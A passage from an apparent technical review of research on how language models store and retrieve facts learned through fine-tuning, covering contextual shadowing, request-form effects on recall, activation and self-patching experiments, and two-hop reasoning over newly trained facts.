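The result agrees with *New News* on the value of questions, but here paraphrases helped too, perhaps because the tests differed. Abonizio and colleagues asked about events that the articles describe, so a reworded article can contain the answer in a more convenient form. In *New News*, the model has to work out an answer such as 28 from the definition of addiplication, and no paraphrase of the definition contains that number.

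Training on questions also risks training on the test by accident. GPT-4o wrote the test questions and, in some runs, the training questions too. Removing the question-writing instruction lowered accuracy a lot when GPT-4o wrote the training data and less when Llama wrote its own, so some of the advantage of GPT-4o's questions may have come from their resemblance to the test. Without any questions in the data, Llama's own rewritings worked better than GPT-4o's, so the method does not need a stronger model to write the training data.

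This study also tested a more realistic version of the prompt route, in which the system must first find the right text. Using a simple keyword search to put the best-matching article in the prompt worked almost as well as supplying the correct one. When the search returned five short excerpts instead, accuracy fell considerably, to roughly the level of training on paraphrases. The gap between prompting and training therefore also depends on how the search divides the texts.

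Abonizio and colleagues measured specificity with seven standard tests of reading and common sense. A little training on the articles raised the average score, but more training gradually lowered it. Adding a retrieved passage to the prompt hurt scores more than nearly all the training methods did, because the test questions had nothing to do with the news. A real system could avoid some of this harm by searching only when a question requires it.

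### When the news comes first

Park and colleagues put the news and a question about it in the same training example, much as a textbook chapter combines text and questions. Each example began with a short exchange that stated the news, followed by a question-answer pair. The model learned almost nothing from these examples. The same thing happened with paraphrases and implications, and in models of every size. The researchers named this effect contextual shadowing.

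Their explanation follows from next-token loss. Suppose a training example contains a question about the addiplication of 5 and 2, followed by the answer "(5 + 2) × 2 = 14". In the table, each part of the answer is a single token and the probabilities are made up.

| Part of the answer | Probability without the news | Loss | Probability with the news before it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5 + 2) | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
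| × 2 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| = 14 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 5.35 | | 0.21 |

Without the news, the model has no definition of the operation, so it predicts the first two parts poorly. It predicts the last part well either way, because that part is ordinary arithmetic. Nearly all of the loss therefore falls on the first two parts, which express the definition. When the news comes first, the model can use the definition in the prompt, and the loss is 96% lower before any training.

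Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each weight. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the score *z* that the model gives the correct token is

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

where *p* is the probability of that token. For the part "× 2", the push towards the right answer has a strength of 0.95 without the news and 0.05 with it, so it is 19 times weaker.

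The remaining gradient is also poorly directed, because the model can lower the remaining loss by attending more closely to the definition in the prompt, which does not help it answer a later question when the news is not in the prompt. The statement of the news is one of the assistant's replies, so it probably still contributes to training, but only in the way ordinary fine-tuning on the news does.

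Park and colleagues present this as an interpretation, but other results fit it. *Contrast Matters* (2026) trained models on examples that had other labelled examples in the prompt. It estimated how much a model had learned in its weights by checking whether its predictions stayed the same when the prompt contained random examples and when it contained none. This score was lowest when the prompt examples during training resembled the one the model had to label, and those models were also more inclined to copy labels from the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues also got better results from augmented data when each sentence was a separate training example, and they suspected the same cause.

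In practice, this means separating a statement from its uses before training. Scientific papers and textbooks usually define a term and then apply it, and Park and colleagues warn that a model trained on the whole document may learn neither the term nor its consequences well. The warning is most convincing when a term appears in only one document. A term that appears in many documents will often turn up without its definition, so the model has to rely on its weights.

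### When training weakens the use of the prompt

Training on the news can also interfere with a model's use of the news in its prompt. Park and colleagues tested the models throughout training, both with the news in the prompt and without it. In most runs, accuracy with the news in the prompt fell for a time while accuracy without it rose. They call this the curse of overexposure. It was clearest for the 7-billion-parameter model on the events. It occurred with ordinary fine-tuning as well as with the three kinds of generated data, and accuracy often recovered after longer training.

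They suspect that repeated exposure damages the circuits that read the prompt, but could not identify the cause. It may partly be that the training made little use of these circuits. The question-answer examples never contained the news, so a model lowered its loss by answering from its weights. Similarly, models in *Contrast Matters* that were trained with random, unhelpful examples in the prompt quickly lost their ability to learn from the prompt. But lack of use would not explain the recovery.

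Overexposure temporarily lowers the fine-tuned model's accuracy when it reads the news in its prompt. Measuring prompt accuracy with that model instead of the original would make the gap look smaller, even though training had stored nothing more. Overexposure also matters to anyone who plans to train a model on the news and then retrieve the same articles for its prompts.

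## Capitals and currencies: facts that are stored but answer only to some wordings

The model that was trained on the news of Git's `ai` merge strategy, and then answered that no such strategy exists, may still have been able to reproduce the news. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a fact together with one wording of it, so when the model fails on another wording, it may have learned the fact too weakly, or it may have learned the fact well but not how to retrieve it from that wording.

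Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these possibilities by giving two copies of a model different practice with request forms, then teaching both copies the same new facts from the same text. Any difference in how the copies retrieve those facts must come from the earlier practice.

### Two copies, one set of new facts

Most of the detailed tests use Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and 2,000 invented country-capital pairs. In stage one, each copy of the model trains on the same 1,000 pairs. The statement-only model trains on them as sentences, such as "The capital of A is B." The five-form model trains on each pair as that sentence, a label ("Capital of A: B."), an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, and a short dialogue. Both training texts have the same length.

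In stage two, both copies trained on the other 1,000 pairs, written only as sentences and scattered through Wikipedia text. Each new fact appeared about eleven times in each copy's training. Jang and colleagues then asked for 300 of the new capitals in eight forms, of which only the training sentence had appeared in either stage. An answer counted as correct if the model's most probable continuation began with the right capital. Scores are averages over eight training runs.

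| Request | Statement-only model (%) | Five-form model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Both copies give the new capitals almost perfectly when asked in the training wording, but the statement-only model never produces the right one in list form ("- Capital of X:"). As far as the researchers could measure, it had learned the facts as well as the other copy. In the training wording, both assigned the correct answer about the same probability, with about the same margin over the best wrong answer.

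Longer training did not help either. With 4,800 updates in stage two instead of 1,200, the statement-only model still scored 0.0% in list form in every run. A learning rate five times lower gave the same result. More training on the sentence made the model better at completing it, but the loss did not reward answering after a colon.

The pattern held for currencies, populations, founders of organisations and birth years, and in other small models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the list-form score was 4.8% after statement-only practice and 99.7% after practice in five forms. With LoRA in stage two, the scores were 0.0% and 83.6%.

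The five-form model succeeded on a narrower range of wordings than "new request forms" suggests. The list form is the practised label with a dash in front, and "The capital of X:" is the practised instruction without the word "Name". All four additional forms in stage one put a colon just before the answer. The two test forms that share no pair of neighbouring tokens with the practice, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved only to 16.5% and 22.7%. Practice therefore carried over very well to new facts but only to a limited extent to new wordings.

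### What the practice teaches

The practice can use false facts, or facts of a different kind. When stage one paired every country with another country's capital, the model then averaged 68.1% on the list form and "The capital of X:", compared with 1.2% after statement-only practice. It averaged 94.4% after practice on currencies and 98.5% after practice on correct capitals in all five forms. The wrong capitals may not be the reason for the lower score, because the text with wrong capitals used only the label form and the researchers did not match its length to the others.

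Practice can also happen alongside the new facts. When Jang and colleagues wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms and the rest as sentences, the model answered 38.1% of list requests about facts it had seen only as sentences. At 20%, it answered 74.4%. When they rewrote 5% of the facts as paraphrases of the sentence, such as "X's capital is Y", it answered 0.3%. This may help explain why paraphrases did so little in the invented-news experiments. Paraphrases vary the wording, but not necessarily in the way that later requests differ from the training text.

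The wording matters most at the end of the request. The statement-only model scored 94.8% on "- Capital of X is" but 0.0% on the same words with a colon in place of "is". Jang and colleagues fixed sixteen request forms in advance and counted how many of the last tokens before the answer matched the training sentence. Average accuracy was 2% with one matching token, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Meaning had much less influence. "For X, the capital is" scored 2.2%, even though it contains every important word of the training sentence, because the country's name no longer comes right before "is". The relation word matters too, since "The main city of X is" scored only 18.7%. Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before the request made almost no difference.

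A much smaller test of a different method supports the same conclusion. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a way to write facts about a user into a model as small local edits. When each edit used one phrasing, the model ranked the right answer first for half of twenty other phrasings, mostly those that ended in the same tokens as the one used in the edit. Writing each fact in all five phrasings raised this to 100% but took five times as many edits.

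### Replacing one hidden state

The model predicts the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the last token of the request, which Jang and colleagues call the context state. To test whether this state blocks retrieval, they used activation patching on the statement-only model. They asked for a capital in list form and replaced the context state at layer 4 of 24 with one from another prompt.

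| Change while the model answers a list request | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| State from "The capital of X is", same country | 96.3 |
| State from the same sentence about a different country | 95.1 |
| State from "The currency of X is" | 94.6 |
| State from "The weather today is" | 73.4 |
| Random vector of the same size | 0.0 |

The state from a sentence about a different country is the most informative, because it cannot carry the capital of X. The answer must therefore come from what the model's weights do with the name X in the list request. The weights contain the fact, but the ordinary list request fails to retrieve it. The reverse patch, which put the list-form state into a request in the training wording, reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

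Part of this result is unsurprising, because the state at the last token contains only that token before the first layer, and swapping it there is the same as changing the colon to "is". At layer 4, much of the benefit still comes from that word, which is why a state from a sentence about the weather works so well. By layer 6, the word is no longer enough. The weather state restores 1.8%, while states from sentences about a country still restore at least 70%. At that layer, the useful part seems to include a signal that the sentence should be completed with something about a named thing.

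Replacing the whole state is not necessary. The researchers took the average difference between the context states of "The value of X is" and "The value of X:" and scaled it to a unit vector, *û*. The two prompts share everything but their endings and do not mention capitals, so this direction carries no fact about them. They then added it to the state in the failing request:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{list}} + \lVert r \rVert\, \hat u, \qquad r = \bar h_{\text{sentence}} - \bar h_{\text{list}}$$

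Here *r* is the average difference between the sentence-form and list-form states for capitals, and is used only to set the size of the step. Adding the direction raised list-form accuracy from 0.0% to 92.1%. A direction built from prompts about people's birth years raised list-form accuracy for capitals to 91.0%.

Adding *r* gave 94.5%, but adding *r* without its component along *û* gave only 1.0%. Some of that drop comes from taking away most of the vector, because removing random directions equally close to *r* left 15.1% on average. The result therefore does not show that *û* is the only direction that matters.

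### Changing the state only during training

Patching shows that the context state controls retrieval once a model has learned a fact. It does not show that the state matters while the model is learning. For that, Jang and colleagues started again from the statement-only model and repeated stage two with exactly the same sentences. This time, they moved the context state in each training sentence towards the state that another request form would have produced:

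$$d_f = \bar h_{f} - \bar h_{\text{sentence}}$$

For each sentence, the researchers chose the form *f* at random from the list, the label, the question and none. They computed the averages from facts outside the test set. After training, they removed the shift and tested the model normally on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to build the shift.

| Model and facts | No shift (%) | Random shift (%) | Shift towards request forms (%) |
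|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4 | 10.0 | 94.3 |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6 | 44.5 | 98.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6 | 33.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2 | 72.2 | 99.3 |

Recall in the training wording stayed above 99%. The improvement is larger than the one the researchers got by rewriting 5% of the facts into the request forms, which brought the score on this test to 71.8%, even though no fact in the shifted training appeared outside its sentence.

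The earlier distinction between the write and the address of an edit gives a plausible explanation. In ordinary stage-two training, the loss trains the weights to produce "Y" from the state that follows "The capital of X is", so the address matches that state and little else. With the shift, the weights have to produce "Y" from states like those that follow a colon, so the address matches a wider range of states. The shift is a form of data augmentation that changes hidden states instead of text. However, the test form, "The capital of X:", was again a close match, because it puts a colon before the answer, as the list, the label and the question all do.

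### When practice comes too late

The statement-only model had stored its facts where it could retrieve them with a different ending, but models don't always do this. In the biography experiments in *Physics of Language Models*, training on questions about half of the people did not help the model answer questions about the rest. Probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a hidden state, show why.

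Each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order: birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. From the model's states before the last few words about the employer, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time, but just before the employer's name it was nearly always right. The model had learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it in the biography. A question gives only the person's name, so it leaves out most of what the model needs. The exception was the birth date, which always came directly after the name. The model answered 33% of birth date questions correctly.

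When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. Accuracy on questions rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. Jang's training sentences probably avoided this problem because each has only one fact and puts the country's name just before the answer. A model can therefore recall its training text perfectly but fail on a question either because the fact is tied to the wrong cue or because it is tied to the right name but only one ending.

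Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8% when the training text also included five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people. The probes suggest that the model now attached the single-biography facts to names as well. Unrelated encyclopedic text did not have this effect. Training on biographies and questions together, instead of one after the other, also helped. A model trained this way on the single biographies and on questions about half of the people answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) similarly found that pretrained models learned new Wikipedia documents better when they trained on question-answer pairs before the documents, rather than in the usual order of documents first.

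Practice that comes after a model has learned the facts can succeed if the facts are stored accessibly, as it did for some of the function code in Cook and colleagues' experiments. Two theoretical studies from 2026 show this in models small enough to analyse. Both concern requests made by example, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the model has to infer that the answer should be a country and then recall Greece.

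Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer model on artificial text about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. The model learned the attributes but scored near zero when prompts used examples to indicate which attribute to give. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, it could also answer them for the other half. For a simplified model, they proved that a few training steps are enough to teach it to recognise from the examples which kind of attribute to retrieve, and that these steps need not change the weights linking subjects to their attributes.

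Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, went further and froze the part of the model that holds the facts, so fine-tuning could change only where the model attends. Any improvement therefore had to come from retrieval. They proved that the number of training examples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. In their experiments, eight examples were often enough. The proof assumes that training also shows the model the name of the relation as an intermediate step. It also relies on a construction that stores the facts neatly, and real models may not store them that way.

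### Training formats in larger models

Experiments on larger models also show that the form of the training text matters, though they do not isolate retrieval as cleanly. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, used LoRA to fine-tune two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models. After they trained the larger one on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, it answered 11% of questions about them correctly. They then ran nearly 4,000 experiments that varied the number and type of facts and the formats of the training text and the test. The training text presented facts in question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role play, articles or worked reasoning, with about the same amount of text for each fact.

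They kept only test tasks that a model solved in five out of five attempts with the information in its prompt. This selection made prompt accuracy 100%, so every error after fine-tuning counts towards the gap.

Accuracy was usually highest where the training and test formats matched, as Jang's results would predict. But models trained on question-answer pairs were better at filling a blank in an article than models trained on articles, which matching cannot explain. This is possibly because an article names its subject once and then uses "it" or "this plant" while listing a dozen facts, whereas each question repeats the name next to one fact. In the biography experiments, repeating the full name in every sentence also helped.

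Models did worst on reasoning tasks in every format, even when they could answer direct questions about the same facts. Numbers were harder to learn than categories, and the wrong answers usually had the right order of magnitude. For example, one model gave 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training rose too. These losses seem to come more from weak storage than from wording.

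Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, taught models 126 facts about events of 2024 through one of four tasks. They tested the models with reworded questions that shared only names with the training questions. Average accuracy across the five models in their main comparison was 53% after question answering (their text gives 48%), 34% after filling in blanks, 20% after converting text into a structured data format and 16% after translating the facts from French into English. Before training, most models scored between 5% and 10%.

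Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to how deep an understanding each task requires. The contextual shadowing found by Park and colleagues offers a simpler explanation. In translation and conversion tasks, the text the model is given already contains the fact, whereas a question or a fill-in-the-blank prompt leaves it out.

Accuracy after question-answer training fell to 24% on questions that required applying a fact in a wider context. Larger models learned more: a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 38% on direct questions, and one with 72 billion scored 72%.

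### Reading a failed test

A model that fails one request for a fact may still have learned it. A tester who used only the list form would have concluded that training taught the statement-only Pythia model nothing, while one who used only the training wording would have concluded that training had succeeded completely. Tests therefore need to include at least the training wording and forms that end differently. If the model answers only in the training wording, patching in the context state from a request about another fact can show whether the weights hold the answer.

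Jang's experiment also makes it more likely that the models trained on the documentation of changed functions had stored some of its content. It does not show that a different prompt ending would have produced working code, because choosing a function the prompt doesn't mention takes more than completing a sentence. Models can also fail on reversed facts and two-hop questions for reasons that no change to the last hidden state would fix.

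Jang's models are small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained on facts written as single template sentences, which are far simpler than news or documentation. The experiment never puts the fact in the prompt, so it explains one cause of the gap between knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights but doesn't measure that gap. It is also uncertain whether the training affected only the facts being taught. Pythia-410M had nearly equal losses on ordinary Wikipedia text after the shifted and the randomly shifted training (5.584 and 5.595), so the targeted shift did no more harm than the random one. But a loss of 5.58 is a perplexity of about 266, high for English prose, and the paper doesn't report the model's loss before training.

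The result also depends on a model's earlier training. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of list requests correctly after training on statements only. A random shift during training helped it a lot, and removing the special direction from the restoring vector hardly hurt it, leaving 94.4%. Its original training had probably already taught it to treat a colon much like "is". Models trained to follow instructions have had far more training of this kind, which is one reason Jan's models could answer reworded questions about half the time.

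In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to the fact, or the passage with a question in place of its last sentence. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions, two of them reversed. The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. When models built for reasoning were allowed to reason first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed.

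Rewording a question, however, made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This seems to contradict Jang's result, but both wordings were questions, and large models have been trained to answer questions of every kind. Elhelo and colleagues found differences between request forms when they varied the task itself. The failures Calderon found were concentrated in facts from rarely visited pages and in reversed questions. In well-trained models, then, the ending of a request probably matters much less than it did for Pythia, but facts that appeared rarely in training, or in only one direction, remain hard to retrieve.

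## Biomedical and academic facts: memorised in some layers, needed in others

Changing the ending of a request can make a model produce a fact it seems to lack. It doesn't help when a model gives the fact if asked directly but can't use it as a step towards another answer. Dai and colleagues studied this second failure with real facts and found that copying a hidden state from one layer of the fine-tuned model to another often fixed it. They conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers that the model's reasoning does not use.

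### Chains and intersections

The facts come from STaRK, a benchmark built on large databases, and cover biomedicine and academic research. Dai and colleagues turned each fact into a question with a short answer. Before training, their six models, with one to eight billion parameters, gave the expected answer to between 3.8% and 6.0% of 1,000 questions. Some questions have many true answers, so a model that didn't know the expected one may still have known something about the subject.

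Two of the training questions are which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The chaining question, which is not in the training data, is which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo, so IGFBP3 is the bridge entity. In the stories about invented people such as Adam Jacobson, the new fact led to something the model had already learned, but here the model has to learn both facts from fine-tuning.

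An intersection question asks what two things have in common. For example, the model learns that the protein ALB carries the drugs acitretin and propiolactone, along with distracting facts such as a side effect of acitretin. The test asks which protein carries both. A model can answer correctly by repeating the answer to either training question, so a high score is weak evidence of reasoning.

### Lower accuracy and later arrival

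Dai and colleagues measure the failure in two ways and call it the Knowing–Using Gap:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{mem}} - A_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}}$$

*A*_mem is the share of trained facts that the model recalls at the end of training, and *A*_gen is its accuracy on the chaining or intersection questions. *T*_mem is the number of passes through the training data before the model recalls the facts, and *T*_gen is the number of passes before it starts answering the test question correctly ten times in a row. Both accuracies come from the fine-tuned model with nothing about the facts in its prompt, so the difference between them is not the gap between prompting and training.

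When the researchers trained each model on 1,000 facts at once with LoRA, it recalled between 97.4% and 99.8% of them but answered only 4.6% to 18.2% of the chaining questions. Intersection accuracy was between 77.4% and 98.2%. Larger models did little better at chaining, and Qwen2.5-3B's chaining accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% as the number of training facts varied from 100 to 10,000.

To measure the delay between memorising facts and being able to chain them, they trained a fresh copy of the model for each test question, using only the facts behind that question. With LoRA, Qwen2.5-3B needed an average of 10.9 passes to memorise the facts and 16.9 to answer the chaining question reliably. With full fine-tuning, it needed 2.5 and 4.6. The chaining averages include only the runs that eventually succeeded, so they cover a different set of questions from the memorisation averages.

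Chaining accuracy was also higher in these small runs, at 32% for Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA and 61% with full fine-tuning. These figures may overstate how well the models chained facts, because a model that has just learned two new answers, one of them a drug, can guess which to give when a question asks for a drug.

The study never puts both facts in the prompt, so it doesn't establish that models of this size can chain two facts without writing out the steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that models could chain facts this way when both were in the prompt. But in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, models with eight billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-hop question with all the facts in the prompt. So some of the low chaining accuracy may have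 nothing to do with storage.

### Copying a state to another layer

To find out where the new facts were, Dai and colleagues used self-patching, a form of activation patching in which the copied state comes from the same model reading the same question. For the embryo question, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state of the word "embryo" at every layer.
2. Choose a source layer and a target layer, such as 20 and 10.
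3. Run the question again. At layer 10, replace the state of "embryo" with the one saved from layer 20, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Record whether the answer is now correct, then repeat for every other pair of layers.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, which makes 784 pairs of layers. Unlike causal tracing, self-patching doesn't need a run in which the model answers correctly, so it also works on questions the model always gets wrong. The researchers repeated the scan as training went on.

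The results form a square map, with a row for each source layer and a column for each target layer. On the diagonal, the two layers are the same and copying the state changes nothing, so those scores show how the model does unaided. A high score off the diagonal means that a state from one layer would produce the right answer if it were copied into another.

Before the model memorises the facts, almost no copy helps. Around the time it memorises them, a region of successful pairs appears away from the diagonal, although the model still answers wrongly without help. In a run that goes on to generalise, this region spreads until it covers the diagonal, and the model then answers correctly without help. In a run that fails to generalise, the region stops spreading before it covers the diagonal.

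Of 26 LLaMA runs that eventually generalised, 73% had at least one pair that fully restored the answer at the moment of memorisation. The unaided model was right in only 12% of the runs at that point. For 43 Qwen runs, the figures were 63% and 5%.

According to the researchers, the runs stall because answers the model already predicts well produce almost no gradient, as in contextual shadowing. The training data doesn't reward the model for chaining facts, so the weights stop changing whether or not the model can use the facts.

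### What the copying recovers

The table shows chaining accuracy on the biomedical facts after training on 1,000 facts at once. A question counts as recovered by self-patching if any pair of layers gives the right answer.

| Model (chaining accuracy, %) | Unaided | Unrelated fact's state copied in | Written reasoning | Self-patching, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 44.0 |
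| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 18.4 | 28.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 19.4 | 39.0 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 20.7 | – | 40.4 |

On the academic facts, self-patching raised Qwen2.5-7B from 6.8% to 31.0%.

In about 500 small runs that had memorised their facts but never generalised, the score depended on the position of the copied state. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.64 for the first entity ("embryo" in the example), 0.40 for the marker at the end of the prompt, 0.20 for the words expressing either relation and 0.14 for a random position.

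Copying one of the model's own states adds no outside information, so the patched model must be using what was already in its weights and the question. This is good evidence that the facts were not simply missing. But the researchers choose the pair of layers after seeing which one gives the right answer, and that choice does add information. A choice among 784 pairs can carry almost ten bits, enough in principle to pick out one answer among several hundred.

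For example, suppose that every copy made the model give a random answer from its training, with a one in a thousand chance of being right. If the 784 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed for 54% of the questions. Luck must contribute much less than that, because neighbouring layers have similar states and so the real attempts are far from independent. The control, which copied in an unrelated fact's state, should measure this contribution, but it only copied states into the layer they came from. It had 28 attempts per question in Qwen2.5-7B instead of 784, so 19.4% is probably too low a baseline.

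The pattern of successes is more convincing, because luck alone would not produce such regular results. The best pairs copy from early or late layers into middle ones, and copying into the last layers never helps. An earlier experiment in *Patchscopes* (2024) also found late target layers ineffective, probably because the model has already passed the information on to the end of the question by those layers. Dai and colleagues also copied the entity's state from the training question into the chaining question, and the success rates of the layer pairs were much the same as before, with a correlation of 0.80.

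The researchers describe 50.4% as an upper bound. It is not the accuracy of a usable method, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which pair to pick.

### Wrong place or too few layers

Self-patching closely resembles back-patching, which Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, applied to facts learned in pretraining. They took two-hop questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts, and copied states from later layers to earlier ones. Copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions, depending on the model and the position. Models can therefore know facts from pretraining and still fail to chain them, as they do with fine-tuned facts.

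Biran and colleagues think that the model finds the bridge entity in its early layers and looks up the second fact in later ones, which may not contain that fact. Copying a state back to an earlier layer lets the second lookup happen in the early layers. It also adds computation, because the state passes through some layers twice.

However, extra computation can't fully explain Dai's results. Some of their best pairs copy an early state forward, so the word skips several layers and gets less processing than usual. The useful information was therefore present early, but the layers in between had left it in a form the middle layers could not use.

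A patched model can also reach the right answer in a way the normal model never would. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) discusses earlier work in which patches succeeded through a normally dormant pathway, and tests ways of detecting such cases. Dai's experiments show that a different arrangement of states would give the right answer, but they don't show that the model normally answers two-hop questions this way. The estimate could also be too low, because the experiments patch one entity at a time and a fact may be spread over several positions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that interactions between two places in a model are usually much easier to see when researchers patch both at once.

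### Writing the first fact down

A model can get around this problem by reasoning in writing, which requires no knowledge of layers. It can first state that the gene expressed in the embryo is IGFBP3, answering a question close to one it was trained on. It then only has to answer which drug targets IGFBP3, another question it was trained on. As with the fs-sum in the invented-news experiments, the model can use what it has written as it would a fact in the prompt, so it no longer has to find the bridge entity and use it within a single pass through its layers.

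Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on facts about invented people, such as who Russ's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The training data also included 450 worked chains about other people, both with and without written steps. When asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the models did well if they reasoned step by step, but no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

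Written reasoning helped Dai's models less, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 12.4% to 39.0%, although the model recalled 99.6% of the individual facts. If it had recalled both facts that reliably while reasoning, it would have been right about 99% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from the format, since the scoring rejected any output without the label "Answer:", and the model had just been trained for fifty passes on questions with bare answers. On the intersection questions, the instructions to reason in writing lowered its accuracy from 77.4% to 39.8%. The comparison with self-patching is also uneven, because written reasoning gets one attempt and no help from the correct answer.

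Written reasoning can help a model recall even a single fact, which requires no chain of steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models that can answer with or without reasoning first. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The extra tokens apparently give the model room for more computation.

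The content of the reasoning matters more. The researchers extracted the related facts that the model had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often. In a two-hop question, a wrong bridge entity would likewise lead to a wrong answer at the second step.

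Reasoning helps little with facts that a model has not encoded in its weights. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered only 5% to 20% of such facts.

### Training middle layers to match later ones

Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). It adds a term to the usual loss on the answer:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \frac{\big\lVert h_i^{(\text{mid})} - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_i^{(\text{late})}\big)\big\rVert^2}{\big\lVert h_i^{(\text{late})}\big\rVert^2}$$

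*T* is the set of tokens that name the entity in a training question, *h*^(mid) is the hidden state halfway up the network, and *h*^(late) is the state three quarters of the way up. The symbol sg means training treats the late state as fixed, so the middle state has to move towards it. The weight λ sets the term's strength. The method uses no chaining questions in training and needs no patching afterwards.

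| Model (chaining accuracy, %) | Ordinary fine-tuning | LRSD, λ = 1 | Self-patching, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5 | 16.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 18.7 | 54.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.9 | 10.6 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.2 | 15.7 | 40.4 |

The first two columns are averages over three training runs and the last 20 passes. LRSD beat ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve paired runs and hardly affected recall of the trained facts. Accuracy nearly doubled for the Qwen models and rose by about a fifth for the LLaMA models, but the models still answered more than 80% of the chaining questions wrong.

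The researchers chose the two layers by comparing results on Qwen2.5-3B's chaining questions, so that model's score may be slightly inflated. They then used the same relative depths for the other models.

Other results complicate their explanation. With λ = 1, the squared distance between the entity's middle and late states fell from 34–71% of the late state's squared length to about 0.1%, even on chaining questions the model had never seen. Since the two states were almost identical, accuracy should have risen much further if the mismatch between these layers were the main obstacle.

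The layers in between therefore added almost nothing in total to the entity's state, and training may have brought the two states together partly by making those layers less useful.

The direction of the copying also seems to matter less than the explanation suggests. In Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%, compared with 10.2% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same set of trials. This fits the finding that early states can help too, but it doesn't fit a simple account in which knowledge has to move from late layers to middle ones. In later tests on edited facts in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), the method scored between 11% and 25%, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 30%.

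Balesni and colleagues had already tried training facts into chosen layers. They put the first fact of each chain into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12 to 24, so that the model would reach them in the order it needed. Its direct answers to two-hop questions stayed close to chance, so having the facts in the right order is evidently not enough.

### Two other accounts of the failure

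Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts and on two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts. It learned to answer new two-hop questions whenever the second fact came from the larger group, even if the first did not, but always failed when it had seen the second fact only on its own.

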